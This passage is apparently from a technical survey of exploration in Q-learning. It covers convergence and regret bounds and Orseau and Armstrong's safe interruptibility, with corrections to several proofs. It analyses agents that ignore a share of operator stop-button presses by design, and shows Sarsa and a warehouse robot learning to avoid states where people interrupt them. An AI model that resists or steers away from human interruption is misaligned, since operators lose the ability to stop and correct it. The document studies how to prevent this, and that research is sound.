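The lazy version, which is used only in the proof, stands still half of the time. An agent that always goes right in the corridor can be in only one state at any given step, but random pauses make every state possible.

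A lemma connects these quantities to μ_min. For any fixed policy that gives every action at least probability λ,

μ_min ≥ λ^(r_b + 1) δ_b μ_b.

The exponent is the number of choices along a route plus one for the desired action, as in the constant-floor argument of the previous section. In the corridor r_b is 4, so the lemma gives λ⁵, which is the correct power for the misled agent. The lemma's other constants are much less accurate. If uniform choice is both the comparison policy and the behaviour policy, the lemma guarantees a share of only about 1 in 254,000, while the true value is 1 in 62.

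#### The bound on the value error

Over a long run, an entry with share μ(s, a) receives that fraction of the updates. An average step therefore moves it αμ(s, a) of the way to the value that the Bellman operator would give it. The largest error can then shrink by a factor of 1 − αμ_min(1 − γ) per step. This is how the exploration floor enters Nanda and Chen's main theorem, which bounds the mean squared error after k steps with a constant step size α:

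E‖Q_k − Q*‖² ≤ 3‖Q₀ − Q*‖²(1 − αc₁)^k + c₂α + c₃α² log⁴(c₄/α),

where E denotes the mean over runs, ‖·‖ is the largest entry in size, and

c₁ = ½ λ^(r_b + 1) δ_b μ_b (1 − γ).

In the printed theorem, the exponent in c₁ is r_b. This appears to be a slip, because the lemma requires r_b + 1, as does the sample complexity that Nanda and Chen derive from the theorem.

The first term is the influence of the starting table, which fades geometrically. The other two come from noise that a constant step size never removes. They also grow as the floor falls, with c₂ proportional to λ^(−(3r_b + 1)) and c₃ to λ^(−(6r_b + 4))/τ², where τ is the temperature. To reach a mean error of ξ, the agent must choose a step size small enough for the noise terms and then run long enough for the first term to fade. For small ξ, the required number of steps is proportional to

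1/(λ^(4r_b + 2) ξ²),

if logarithmic factors and the remaining constants are left out. The dependence on ξ is the same as for a fixed policy, but the dependence on exploration is much worse.

In the corridor, the power of 1/λ is 18, so reducing ε from 1 to 0.1 multiplies this bound by 10¹⁸. The same change raises 1/μ_min only about 54,000-fold, even if left looks best throughout. The formula is an upper bound, so it does not show that the agent becomes 10¹⁸ times slower.

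Much of the difficulty in the proof arises because the agent's recent visits reflect earlier policies, so they may not match the long-run visit shares of its current one. Nanda and Chen split the resulting error into a random part, whose mean is zero given the past, and a remainder that they control by limiting how much the policy changes per step. Softmax at a positive temperature provides that limit. A lower temperature makes the policy more sensitive to each update, which explains the 1/τ² in c₃.

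### Better values and worse behaviour

A higher floor makes the table converge faster but also makes the agent take more bad actions. Nanda and Chen capture both effects in a bound on the loss from the policy that the agent is following. At step k, the action values of that policy differ from Q* by at most

2γ/(1 − γ) × ‖Q_k − Q*‖ + 2ε/(1 − γ)² + τ ln|A|/(1 − γ)

for ordinary softmax. Their theorem states the squared version, averaged over runs.

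The first term comes from errors in the table and shrinks as the agent learns. The other two remain even if the table is perfect. The agent picks a random action with probability ε, and each such choice loses at most 2/(1 − γ), because no reward exceeds 1 in size. Softmax adds a loss of at most τ ln|A| per choice. These losses can recur at every later step, which multiplies both terms by 1/(1 − γ).

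For the corridor with ε = 0.1, the middle term is 20, which is useless because no policy there can lose more than 10. If the table is perfect and the agent acts greedily except when it explores, the true loss is at most 0.21. For the middle term to guarantee a loss that small, ε would have to be about 0.001. At that ε, 1/μ_min would be about 3 × 10¹⁶ while left looked like the best action.

Nanda and Chen tested the trade-off in a ring of 20 states with ten actions. Nine actions stay in the same state and give no reward, while the tenth moves to the next state and gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.99, Q* is 99 for staying and 100 for moving. They set the initial Q-values to 100 for staying and 90 for moving, so the wrong actions started with higher values.

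With ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the table converged more slowly than under uniformly random actions, and the results varied more between runs. Among the policies that the agent followed for ε = 0.01, 0.05, 0.08 and 0.1, again with τ = 0.1, those with smaller ε improved more slowly but eventually came closer to optimal.

The ring is easier to explore than the corridor because no action sends the agent back to the start. If the same action looks best in every state, the agent spends equal time in all 20 states. It then visits the least visited state-action pair on at least 1 in 2,000 steps at ε = 0.1, compared with 1 in 200 when it chooses actions uniformly. But r_b is 19 here, so Nanda and Chen's sample complexity contains λ to the power −78, which is 10¹⁵⁶ at ε = 0.1. The simulations support the direction of the trade-off but provide little evidence about whether the high powers in the bound are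 necessary.

How much to explore also depends on what the agent is for. If only the final policy matters, the agent can explore heavily and return the greedy policy at the end, which removes the two permanent terms from the bound. If the rewards during learning matter, the agent has to explore less over time.

### Regret when exploration fades

Singh, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation*, present what they describe as the first regret bounds for ordinary Q-learning in discounted processes without optimistic bonuses. Their regret over N steps is

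(1 − γ) Σ_n [V*(s_n) − the expected discounted reward from step n onwards],

where V*(s) is the largest Q* value in state s. At each step, the agent's expected future reward is compared with the best possible from its current state. The factor 1 − γ puts the loss on the scale of a single reward.

In the corridor, an agent that always goes left in state 0 incurs regret of about 0.06 per step. With ε fixed at 0.1, an agent that has already learned Q* still incurs about 0.022 per step. Total regret grows linearly in both cases, so sublinear regret requires exploration to decay toward zero.

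#### Softmax exploration

Their softmax agent uses the temperature τ_n = 1/(b ln n) at step n, apart from a constant offset in n, where b controls how quickly it cools. With rewards between 0 and 1, two entries in the Q-table differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so every action has at least n^(−κ) times the weight of the best action, where κ = b/(1 − γ). For κ below 1/6 and step sizes of order 1/n, they prove that, with high probability, the table's error falls at least as fast as n^(−(1/2 − 3κ)), up to logarithmic factors. The standard GLIE schedules reduce exploration in proportion to one over the number of visits to a state, which is much faster than this result allows.

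Regret also depends on the gap, the smallest difference between the value of an optimal action and that of a suboptimal one in the same state. With κ at most 1/8 and slightly larger step sizes, the regret is at most of the order of

N^(1/2 + 4κ)/(1 − γ)^3.5 + N^(1 − b × gap/2),

again apart from logarithms. The first term reflects errors in the table and calls for slow cooling. The second comes from choosing actions that the agent could already recognise as worse, and it calls for fast cooling.

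In the corridor, the gap is 0.06, from the two actions in state 0, and b can be at most 0.0125. The second term is then about N^0.9996. Halving that bound on the average regret per step would take around 10⁸⁰⁰ times as many steps. Even a large gap helps only moderately. No gap can exceed 1/(1 − γ), so the two terms balance best at κ = 1/9, which gives N^(17/18), or about N^0.944.

#### Smoothed epsilon-greedy exploration

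To get a rate that does not depend on the gap, Singh, Chandak and colleagues use the same mixture of uniform and softmax choice as Nanda and Chen, but let both parts fade. At step n, ε is n^(−d) and the temperature is n^(−e), again apart from the offset. They choose d = 0.1 − e, with e below 0.05, and step sizes of order n^(−0.9). With high probability, the regret is then at most of the order of

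N^(0.9 + 2e)/(1 − γ)³,

so the power can be made as close to 0.9 as desired. Exploration alone accounts for much of this, because the sum of n^(−0.1) over N steps is about 1.1 N^0.9. Since 1/(1 − γ)³ is 1,000 in the corridor, the bound is below the trivial limit of N only after about 10³⁰ steps, even without its constants and logarithms.

Singh, Chandak and colleagues regard the softmax part as a technical device that leaves the agent effectively epsilon-greedy, but with the cooling rates in this theorem, that is true only after an extremely long time. For e = 0.01, which gives a regret of N^0.92, the temperature after a billion steps is still 0.81. At that temperature, an agent in the corridor with a perfect table would go left on about 48% of its visits to state 0.

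The guarantee also cannot extend to every communicating process. One counterexample is a corridor with 20 states and a reward at the far end large enough to make going right optimal. Since d is greater than 1/20, the path-length argument in the previous section implies that an agent that wrongly prefers left has a positive probability of never discovering the reward. Its regret then grows linearly. The softmax part does not change this, because it eventually fades faster than any power of n.

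The difference is how quickly μ_min may fall. In their softmax analysis, Singh, Chandak and colleagues assume it falls no faster than the floor on a single action's probability, up to a constant factor. This is reasonable if the agent keeps returning to every state under any policy. In the five-state corridor, however, μ_min can fall as the fifth power of the floor.

For comparison, epsilon-greedy exploration achieves regret of about N^(2/3) in bandits, and optimistic methods achieve about √N. Singh, Chandak and colleagues leave open whether ordinary Q-learning can reach N^(2/3) or whether having several states makes the problem fundamentally harder.

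Neither group's results cover exact epsilon-greedy exploration, where the temperature is zero and the policy no longer changes smoothly with the Q-table. Nanda and Chen knew of no finite-time analysis of Q-learning with this rule, and they name providing one as the immediate next step.

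## Exploration when the learner can be interrupted

A minimum exploration rate holds only while the agent chooses its own actions. If a human operator can take over, for example to stop a robot before it breaks something, the operator's choices replace some of the agent's, including some exploratory ones. This is a problem when the agent has to keep learning during operation because its world keeps changing. Otherwise, one can train the agent without interruptions and let the operator interrupt the finished policy. Orseau and Armstrong showed how Q-learning can still visit every state-action pair infinitely often when it is interrupted during learning.

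### The interruption scheme

Orseau and Armstrong describe interruptions by a triple (I, θ, π_INT):

- I is the agent's built-in rule for whether an interruption is called for. It gives each state s a number I(s) from 0 to 1, and it may respond to a signal from an operator's remote control or to a detector that recognises the edge of a cliff.
- θ (theta) is the probability that the agent obeys when the rule calls for an interruption.
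- π_INT is the interruption policy, which the agent follows when it obeys. It may make a robot step back from the cliff or simply stop moving.

When the agent is not obeying a call, it follows its base policy π, such as epsilon-greedy. The resulting behaviour is the interrupted policy, which takes action a in state s with probability

θ I(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ I(s)) π(a | s).

Suppose that in the corridor, an operator presses a stop button at every step, so that I is 1 in every state, and π_INT always goes left. An epsilon-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that has learned Q* would go right with probability 0.95 without interruptions. With θ = 0.9, it goes right with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095.

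Orseau and Armstrong stress that θ and I both belong to the agent, and that neither describes how often the operator presses the button. Together they set the chance that the agent obeys a press. If I is 1 after every press, that chance is θ, so an agent with θ = 0.9 ignores one press in ten by design. The designer can therefore choose θ without knowing how the operator will behave.

The scheme changes the agent's actions but not the rewards or transitions. The Q-learning update is the same for a forced step left as for any other step left. The convergence theorem applies whatever the source of the visits, including a person at the controls, so interruptions threaten Q-learning's convergence by preventing visits. Sarsa has a further problem, which is covered in the next section. For simplicity, I and π_INT depend only on the current state. Orseau and Armstrong point out that I could also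 depend on the past, because I influences the policy and not the environment.

The aim is an agent that learns the task as if the interruptions were not part of it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with which Armstrong was affiliated, explained in its announcement of the paper that such an agent should act as though it will never be interrupted again, however many interruptions it has experienced. MIRI regards this as one part of corrigibility, its term for an agent's willingness to let its operators correct it.

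### Why certain obedience can end exploration

An agent that always obeys may never learn what the operator prevents it from trying. Suppose π_INT goes left, θ is 1, and the operator presses the button whenever the agent reaches state 4 of the corridor. The agent never goes right in state 4, so its table converges to the misleading values in the section on missing pairs. If the operator then stops interrupting the agent, its greedy policy still goes left everywhere.

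A constant θ below 1 restores infinite exploration in a communicating process if ε is also constant, because the agent then takes each action with probability at least (1 − θ)ε/|A|, whatever the operator does. But the agent also ignores a fixed share of button presses forever, which defeats the purpose of the button.

Orseau and Armstrong therefore require θ to rise to 1. They call a base policy safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, there is a sequence of θ values with limit 1 under which the base policy still becomes optimal. The agent's experience comes from the interrupted policy, but the test of optimality assumes no further interruptions.

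Even a constant θ can make exploration extremely slow. In the corridor with ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, suppose the operator presses at every step to force the agent left. While left looks best, the agent then goes right with probability 0.005 instead of 0.05. A full pass through the corridor needs five steps right in a row, so its probability falls by a factor of 100,000, and the average wait for the first pass rises from 3.4 million steps to about 320 billion. If the operator presses only in state 4, the wait grows about tenfold, because only one of the five steps is affected.

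In many cases, full obedience does not prevent exploration. The agent follows its base policy with probability 1 − θI(s). If I(s) never exceeds 0.9, this probability is at least 0.1 even when θ is 1. Obedience also rules out no action if π_INT takes every action with some fixed positive probability. Exploration can fail under full obedience when I is 1 in some state and π_INT never takes one of the actions there. The definition covers every possible I and π_INT, so a proof has to cover this worst case.

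### Int-GLIE policies

GLIE asks a single policy to explore for ever and to become greedy in the limit. An interrupted agent has a base policy and an interrupted policy, and Orseau and Armstrong divide the two demands between them. They call the interrupted policy int-GLIE if

1. the base policy is greedy in the limit, and
2. the interrupted policy visits every state-action pair infinitely often.

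If θ also tends to 1, Q-learning is safely interruptible. The visits make the table converge to Q*, and the base policy becomes optimal because it becomes greedy with respect to that table.

Their Proposition 11 gives two ways to achieve this with an epsilon-greedy base policy in a communicating process. One uses the visit count n(s):

ε = c/√n(s) and θ = 1 − c′/√n(s),

where c and c′ are constants above 0 and at most 1. The proof adapts the argument for GLIE schedules that Singh and colleagues gave for agents without interruptions.

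1. On the n-th visit to a state, the base policy takes each action with probability at least ε/|A| = c/(|A|√n).
2. The agent follows its base policy with probability 1 − θI(s). This is at least 1 − θ = c′/√n, because I(s) is at most 1.
3. Each action therefore has probability at least cc′/(|A|n), whatever the operator does.
4. The sum of 1/n over the visits is infinite, so, as with the GLIE schedules, the agent visits every pair infinitely often. The count n(s) therefore grows without limit in every state, ε goes to 0 and θ goes to 1.

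As printed, the proof takes the sum in step 4 over all time steps, but it should sum only over visits to the state. Otherwise, if the agent stopped visiting a state, n(s) would stop growing, the same positive term would be added at every later time step, and the sum would still be infinite.

With square roots in both schedules, the probability of exploring and the probability of ignoring an interruption each shrink as 1/√n(s). In the worst case, the agent tries a neglected action only when it does both, so the probability of trying it is proportional to 1/n(s), as it is under ε = c/n(s) without interruptions. If the agent kept ε = c/n(s) and used θ = 1 − c′/√n(s), that probability would instead be proportional to n(s)^(−3/2). The sum of these probabilities is finite, so the agent might stop trying the action for good.

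#### What the guarantee is worth

Suppose a state has four actions, c and c′ are both 1, and the operator presses the button on every visit. Suppose also that one action is never greedy and π_INT never takes it. The agent tries that action with probability 1/(4n) on the n-th visit, so the expected number of tries after N visits is about (ln N + 0.58)/4. Raising the expected number by one requires about 55 times as many visits. It reaches one after 31 visits, two after about 1,700, and ten after roughly 10¹⁷.

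Over the same run, the agent ignores the n-th press with probability 1/√n. Over N visits these probabilities add up to about 2√N, so the agent ignores about 2,000 presses in a million visits. By then it obeys 99.9% of new presses, but it has tried the neglected action fewer than four times on average. Each state has its own count, so if the agent divides a million steps evenly among five states, it ignores about 4,500 presses in total.

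In the corridor, an operator who always forces the agent left reduces the probability of an exploratory step right to 1/(2n(s)), the same as under the standard GLIE schedule without interruptions. The expected number of full passes in a billion steps is then only about 0.1, compared with about one when ε = 1/√n(s) and there are no interruptions.

### A schedule based on the clock

The other schedule in Proposition 11 depends on the total number of steps t and is the same in every state:

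ε = c/ln t and θ = 1 − c′/ln t,

with both limited to the range from 0 to 1 in the first few steps. It does not require a count of visits, but the proof has to consider whole routes through the process, because the exploration rate keeps falling between visits to a remote state.

Let M be the diameter of the process, defined here so that, for any two states, some policy gets from one to the other in at most M steps on average. That policy arrives within 2M steps with probability at least 1/2, since the average would otherwise be too high. The agent can imitate it by chance. At each step, it must follow its base policy and happen to explore with the right action, which has probability at least ε(1 − θ)/|A|. It needs at most 2M such steps to reach the state and one more to take the desired action there. Within 2M + 1 steps from time t, it therefore visits any given pair with probability at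 least

½ × [cc′/(|A| (ln(t + 2M))²)]^(2M + 1).

The bound in Orseau and Armstrong's printed proof differs slightly. It has one factor of 1/|A| for the final action but omits the 2M factors for the steps that lead there. It also uses the time t + M where it should use t + 2M, and raises cc′ to a higher power than necessary. These differences don't affect the result, because the missing factors are constant, the shift in time makes no difference in the long run, and the extra power of cc′ only makes the bound more conservative.

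To finish the proof, we divide time into consecutive blocks of 2M + 1 steps. Up to constants, the probability of success in a block is at least 1/(ln t)^(4M + 2). The sum of these bounds over the blocks is infinite for any fixed power of ln t, just as the sum of ε = c/ln t is, so the agent visits every pair infinitely often.

Setting ε and 1 − θ both to 1/√t would not work if t is the clock time. In the corridor, an agent with a misleading table would go right with probability 1/(2t) against an operator who always forces it left. The probability of two steps right in a row would be about 1/(4t²), which has a finite sum over t, so the agent might never get past state 1 again. The path-length rule from an earlier section still applies, with ε(1 − θ) in place of ε. If ε and 1 − θ are both t^(−β), their product is t^(−2β), and the corridor requires β to be at most 1/10.

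The logarithmic schedule is safe but very slow. Without interruptions, an agent in the altered corridor, where left always stays greedy, would average 11 full passes in a billion steps with ε = 1/ln t. With θ = 1 − 1/ln t and an operator who always forces it left, the agent would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ steps to average one full pass. In the first billion steps, it would ignore about 51 million presses.

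### How fast obedience can rise

At the end of their paper, Orseau and Armstrong ask whether θ could rise to 1 faster without losing the convergence guarantee. They give no general answer, but one can derive an answer for schedules that count visits to each state.

Let ε_n and θ_n be the values on the n-th visit to a state. In the worst case, the operator presses the button on every visit, π_INT never takes some action, and that action is not greedy. The agent then tries it with probability exactly ε_n(1 − θ_n)/|A|. In every other case the probability is at least as high. In a communicating process, infinite exploration is therefore certain if, in every state,

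the sum of ε_n(1 − θ_n) over the visits is infinite.

The condition is also necessary against such an operator. Suppose the corridor's table starts at 0, ties go to the left, and the operator always forces the agent left. Until the agent first goes right in state 0, right is not the greedy action there. If the sum is finite, there is a positive probability that the agent never goes right in that state.

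Proposition 11 meets the condition with two equal factors of 1/√n, but the factors need not be equal. If exploration falls only like 1/ln n, the agent can use

θ_n = 1 − 1/n,

because the sum of 1/(n ln n) is still infinite. So the answer to the open question is yes, and by a wide margin: on its millionth visit, this agent ignores a press with probability one in a million, compared with one in a thousand under Proposition 11.

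No schedule for θ_n is the fastest that works, but the sum of 1 − θ_n must be infinite. If it is finite, the sum of ε_n(1 − θ_n) is also finite, since ε_n is at most 1. If it is infinite, some ε_n that tends to 0 makes the sum of ε_n(1 − θ_n) infinite. Let S_n be the sum of the values 1 − θ up to visit n, and set ε_n = 1/S_n, or 1 while S_n is below 1. Once S_N exceeds 1, the sum of ε_n(1 − θ_n) grows by at least (S_N′ − S_N)/S_N′ between visits N and N′. For any such N, this bound approaches 1 as N′ increases, so the sum is infinite.

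The agent ignores the n-th press with probability 1 − θ_n, so θ can rise at a given rate only if the expected number of ignored presses is infinite. By Borel–Cantelli, the agent then ignores infinitely many presses. An agent that ignores only finitely many cannot explore forever against the worst operator, whatever its exploration rate.

The same argument works with the roles of ε and 1 − θ exchanged. Any exploration rate with an infinite sum can be paired with a θ that tends to 1. For example, the standard GLIE schedule ε = c/n(s) works with θ = 1 − 1/ln n(s). The square roots in Proposition 11 are therefore convenient but not required.

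#### The price of faster obedience

The table below compares four schedules in a state with four actions. The operator presses the button on every visit, and one action is neither greedy nor chosen by π_INT. Probabilities above 1 in the first two visits count as 1.

| ε | 1 − θ | Ignored presses in a million visits | Expected tries in a million visits | Visits for ten expected tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
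| 1/ln n | 1/ln n | 79,000 | 1,560 | 1,200 |
| 1/√n | 1/√n | 2,000 | 3.6 | 10¹⁷ |
| 1/ln n | 1/n | 14 | 1.05 | a number with 2 × 10¹⁶ digits |
| 1/n | 1/ln n | 79,000 | 1.05 | a number with 2 × 10¹⁶ digits |

With θ = 1 − 1/n and ε = 1/ln n, the expected number of tries grows like ln ln N, so the number of visits needed grows doubly exponentially with the number of tries. The expected number of tries reaches one after about 80,000 visits and two after about 10²⁶⁸. Each further try multiplies the number of digits in the visit count by about 55, whereas under the square-root schedule it multiplies the visit count itself by about 55.

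The last row is the worst choice in the table. That agent ignores as many presses as the one in the first row, but it explores as slowly as the one that ignores only 14. The rate of exploration under interruption depends on the product of ε and 1 − θ, whereas the share of presses ignored depends only on 1 − θ. A designer who wants fewer ignored presses for a given rate of exploration should therefore let ε fall slowly and θ rise quickly, although the agent will then take more random actions when nobody is pressing the button.

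Orseau and Armstrong make a similar trade for a much more general agent, which learns to act well in any computable deterministic environment. It explores in bursts of about log t random steps, and in the original design a burst starts with probability 1/t. The agent needs uninterrupted stretches of exploration to rule out a wrong model of its environment. With the original burst rate, they report, θ would have to be 1 − 1/log log t, which they call "unsatisfyingly slow". Raising the rate to about 1/√t allows θ to be 1 − 1/log t. At the billionth step, with natural logarithms, the agent would ignore about 33% of calls under the slow schedule and 4.8% under the faster one.

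#### Ignoring the button only to explore

Most of the presses that the agent ignores under Proposition 11 don't lead to exploration, because it uses separate random draws to decide whether to obey and whether to explore. In the example with four actions, it ignores about 2,000 presses in a million visits, but takes a random action in only about 14 of those cases and the greedy action in the rest.

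An agent could avoid this by combining the two draws. On a visit where the operator presses the button, it would obey with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise take a uniformly random action. When nobody presses the button, it would follow an ordinary GLIE policy. Every action would still have probability at least 1/(4n) under interruption, but the agent would ignore about 14 presses in a million instead of 2,000. It would take the same number of random actions against the operator's wishes.

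This rule does not fit Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, which applies θ to a base policy that does not change when the button is pressed. In their formula, the base policy would have to be uniformly random on pressed visits, so it would not be greedy in the limit. But the policy the agent follows without interruptions still becomes greedy, and Q-learning's convergence depends only on the visits. As derived above, the agent still has to ignore infinitely many presses, although the expected number it ignores grows only like ln N.

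### Several interrupted agents

Exploration becomes harder when several agents learn at once, such as self-driving cars on the same road, because the outcome depends on what all of them do. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues consider m agents, each with its own interruption scheme. The agents act simultaneously, and their combined actions form a joint action. Infinite exploration now means the agents take every joint action infinitely often in every state.

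Let |A| be the number of joint actions. If the agents explore and disobey independently, all of them ignore their operators and explore at the same step with probability (ε(1 − θ))^m. Each joint action therefore has probability at least

(ε(1 − θ))^m/|A|.

El Mhamdi and colleagues call a decaying ε compatible with interruptions if the agents explore infinitely both without interruptions and, for some choice of θ, with them. They state in Theorem 1 that ε = c/n(s)^(1/m) is compatible, for example with θ = 1 − c′/n(s)^(1/m), and that ε = c/ln t is too, for example with θ = 1 − c′/ln t. They intend these schedules to work even if operators try to interrupt every agent at every step.

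#### An error in the exponent

The example of θ for the visit-based schedule does not work in that worst case. On the n-th visit, ε^m is c^m/n and (1 − θ)^m is c′^m/n, so the bound on the probability of a joint action is

(cc′)^m/(|A|n²).

The sum of 1/n² is finite, but the proof in the paper's appendix gives the product as (cc′)^(1/m)/(|A|n), which is of order 1/n and would have an infinite sum. The error also shows in the single-agent case, m = 1, where the theorem should agree with Proposition 11 but gives ε = c/n and θ = 1 − c′/n where Proposition 11 has square roots.

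A game with two agents and one state shows the consequence. Each agent chooses A or B. They receive a reward of 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 otherwise. They learn joint-action values with γ = 0 from a table that starts at 0. Ties go to A, and operators press both buttons at every step to force A. Here c = c′ = 1. The greedy joint action is for both agents to choose A until they both choose B in the same step. On the n-th visit, each agent chooses B with probability 1/(2n), and both do so with probability 1/(4n²).

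The probability that they never choose B together is the product of 1 − 1/(4n²) over all n, which equals 2/π, or about 64%. In that case they never discover the best joint action. Even so, each agent chooses B infinitely often, because the sum of 1/(2n) is infinite.

The 2m-th root repairs the schedule:

ε = c/n(s)^(1/(2m)) and θ = 1 − c′/n(s)^(1/(2m)).

The bound on each joint action is then (cc′)^m/(|A|n), whose sum is infinite, and for m = 1 the schedule is that of Proposition 11. Another option is to keep the ε of El Mhamdi and colleagues and let obedience rise more slowly, with 1 − θ equal to (1/ln n(s))^(1/m). The bound is then proportional to 1/(n ln n), which also has an infinite sum. The theorem is therefore correct that their ε is compatible with interruptions, and only the accompanying θ is wrong. The paper's later theorems require a compatible ε, so this error does not undermine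 them.

The clock-based schedule needs no correction. With m agents, the probability of exploring along a given route falls like a higher power of 1/ln t, but the sum of these probabilities over t is infinite for every power.

The version that El Mhamdi and colleagues published in the proceedings of the machine-learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS) also contains the m-th roots and leaves the proof to a supplement. None of the three reviews that NIPS (2017) released with the paper mentions the exponent. One reviewer found an error in another proof and could not be fully confident of the results after reading the appendix. Another asked for simulations to show how much better the agents do in practice than in the worst case.

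#### The cost of more agents

Under the corrected schedule, each agent must ignore many more presses as the number of agents grows. If the operators press on every visit and c′ is 1, a single agent ignores about 2,000 presses in a million. Each of two agents ignores about 42,000, and each of ten ignores about 530,000. With El Mhamdi and colleagues' ε instead, each of two agents ignores about 280,000.

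Even then, the agents rarely try a neglected joint action. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. With c = c′ = 1, the corrected schedule gives a neglected joint action a probability of 1/(1,024n) on the n-th visit, so the expected number of tries reaches one only after more than 10⁴⁴⁰ visits. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their schedules are very slow and suggest faster ones for practical use, where operators are unlikely to interrupt every agent at every step.

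Much of the extra disobedience arises because the agents randomise independently. If they used a common random signal to decide when to ignore the operators and when to explore, they would all do both at the same time with probability ε(1 − θ) instead of its m-th power. The square roots of Proposition 11 would then be enough for any number of agents, and each agent would ignore about 2,000 presses in a million. But decentralised agents may not have the coordination that such a signal requires.

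## Whether interruptions distort the learned values

Infinite exploration ensures the agent keeps correcting every entry in its table, but interruptions could still push the entries towards the wrong values. Orseau and Armstrong illustrate this with a warehouse robot. The robot can sort boxes inside for a reward of 0.6, or go outside, for no reward, and then carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying boxes is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside.

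Suppose γ = 0.9 and the robot can carry one box per step while it works outside. Without rain, switching to the outside job permanently is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, while sorting boxes permanently is worth 6. If half of the robot's steps outside earn no reward and end with it back indoors, going outside is worth at most 5.24. A robot that treats the rescues as part of its task will therefore learn to stay inside.

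### Interruptions as the agent's own actions

Orseau and Armstrong avoid part of the problem by changing the robot's behaviour instead of its surroundings. Under the interruption scheme from the previous section, the person's signal makes the robot follow the interruption policy π_INT, which here takes the action "go in". The robot records that it went in and received no reward. It updates its entry for carrying a box only when it carries one, so the rain does not lower that entry.

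Which action gets recorded matters even for Q-learning. Suppose the robot records "carry a box" and a person then picks up the robot. That action now has a different reward and next state, and Q-learning converges to the optimal values of the rainy task, which are 5.24 for going outside and about 6 for sorting. The results below therefore cover only interruptions that replace the agent's action without changing the consequences of any action.

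### The definition

The previous section called a base policy safely interruptible if, for every I and every π_INT, it still becomes optimal under some sequence of θ with limit 1. To make "becomes optimal" exact, let h_t be the history that the interrupted policy has produced by step t. Let V(π | h_t) be the expected discounted reward from then on if the agent follows π without any further interruption, and let π* be the optimal policy. The base policy π becomes optimal if

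V(π* | h_t) − V(π | h_t) → 0 with probability 1.

This is the strong form. The weak form only requires the average of the difference over the first t steps to go to zero, which allows for agents that keep exploring in occasional bursts.

Both values start from the learner's own history. This makes little difference in a communicating process, but the definition also covers environments where a mistake can be permanent. There it would be unfair to compare the learner with a policy that had never made the mistake.

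The definition excludes the rewards the agent collects while its operator interrupts it. Orseau and Armstrong call the policy that maximises those rewards int-optimal. It can be quite different from π*, and they prove with a counterexample that it is not safely interruptible in general. The same counterexample shows that Sarsa is not safely interruptible either.

### Why Q-learning satisfies it

Orseau and Armstrong prove in Theorem 14 that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense if its interrupted policy is int-GLIE and θ tends to 1 in every state. The proof, outlined in the previous section, shows that the table converges to Q* and that the base policy becomes greedy with respect to Q*. The schedules in that section work for every I and every π_INT, as the definition requires.

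The table converges to Q* despite the interruptions because of the target, r + γ max_b Q(s′, b). A forced action has the same consequences as a freely chosen one. An interruption can determine the agent's next action, in s′, but the target uses the highest Q-value there whatever the agent does. The average target therefore contains neither θ nor π_INT. Interruptions change how often the agent updates each entry, but not the value the entry approaches.

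### Why Sarsa fails

Sarsa's target is r + γQ(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent takes next. If the operator forces that action, its value enters the target. Under a GLIE policy, the effect of exploration on the target fades, but the effect of interruptions persists because the definition requires θ to rise to 1.

Orseau and Armstrong's counterexample has two states, s₁ and s₂, and a discount factor of 0.5. In s₁, action a gives a reward of 1 and leads to s₂, while b gives 0.9 and leaves the agent in s₁. In s₂, a gives 1 and b gives 0. The operator interrupts only in s₂, where the agent then takes b with probability θ.

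- The optimal policy always takes a. Without interruptions it earns 1 at every step, which is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2.
- A policy that always takes b in s₁ never reaches s₂, so the operator never interrupts it. It is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8.
- If θ is at least 0.5, the optimal policy is worth less than 1.75 under interruption. It earns 1 in s₁ and at most 0.5 on average in s₂, which counts as 0.25 after discounting. Even if it earned 1 at every later step, that would add only 0.5.

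An agent that maximises its reward under these interruptions therefore stays in s₁. Under the definition, its policy falls short of the optimal one by 2 − 1.8 = 0.2 at every step, so it fails even the weak form.

The bound of 1.75 holds wherever the actions in s₂ lead. If both lead back to s₁, one can calculate the exact values. Avoiding s₂ is then better once θ exceeds 0.3, and the two algorithms converge to the values in the following tables as θ approaches 1.

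| State and action | Q-learning | Sarsa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s₁, a | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| s₁, b | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| s₂, a | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| s₂, b | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Sarsa still ranks a above b in s₂, where the operator interrupts. The reversal is one step earlier, in s₁, where Sarsa learns to avoid going to s₂ because the target for that move includes the value of the action forced there.

Because interruptions don't distort its learned values, the Q-learning agent keeps going to s₂, where the operator stops it almost every time. Its actual rewards therefore alternate between 1 and 0, giving it a return of 1.33 from s₁, well below the 1.8 that Sarsa's agent earns by avoiding s₂.

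### Safe Sarsa

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by changing one term in its update. Their version, Safe Sarsa, draws a new a′ for the target from the base policy in s′, and the agent need not take that action. In the example, when the operator forces b in s₂, ordinary Sarsa uses Q(s₂, b) in its target for (s₁, a). Safe Sarsa samples from the epsilon-greedy base policy, which almost always selects a once exploration has faded, so Q(s₁, a) approaches 2. By Theorem 17, Safe Sarsa is safely interruptible in the strong sense whenever its policy is int-GLIE. The update no longer depends on θ, and the rest of the proof is the same as for Q-learning.

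Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether every learning algorithm can be repaired this easily. One unclear case they mention is policy search, which adjusts a policy directly instead of learning action values.

### Whether the off-policy property is what matters

Orseau and Armstrong argue that Q-learning is immune to interruptions because it is off-policy. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, dispute that explanation. They extend the Markov decision process with a function that gives the probability of each executed action, given the state and the agent's entire policy. This covers interruptions, hardware faults, safety filters and supervisors who inspect the policy before letting it act.

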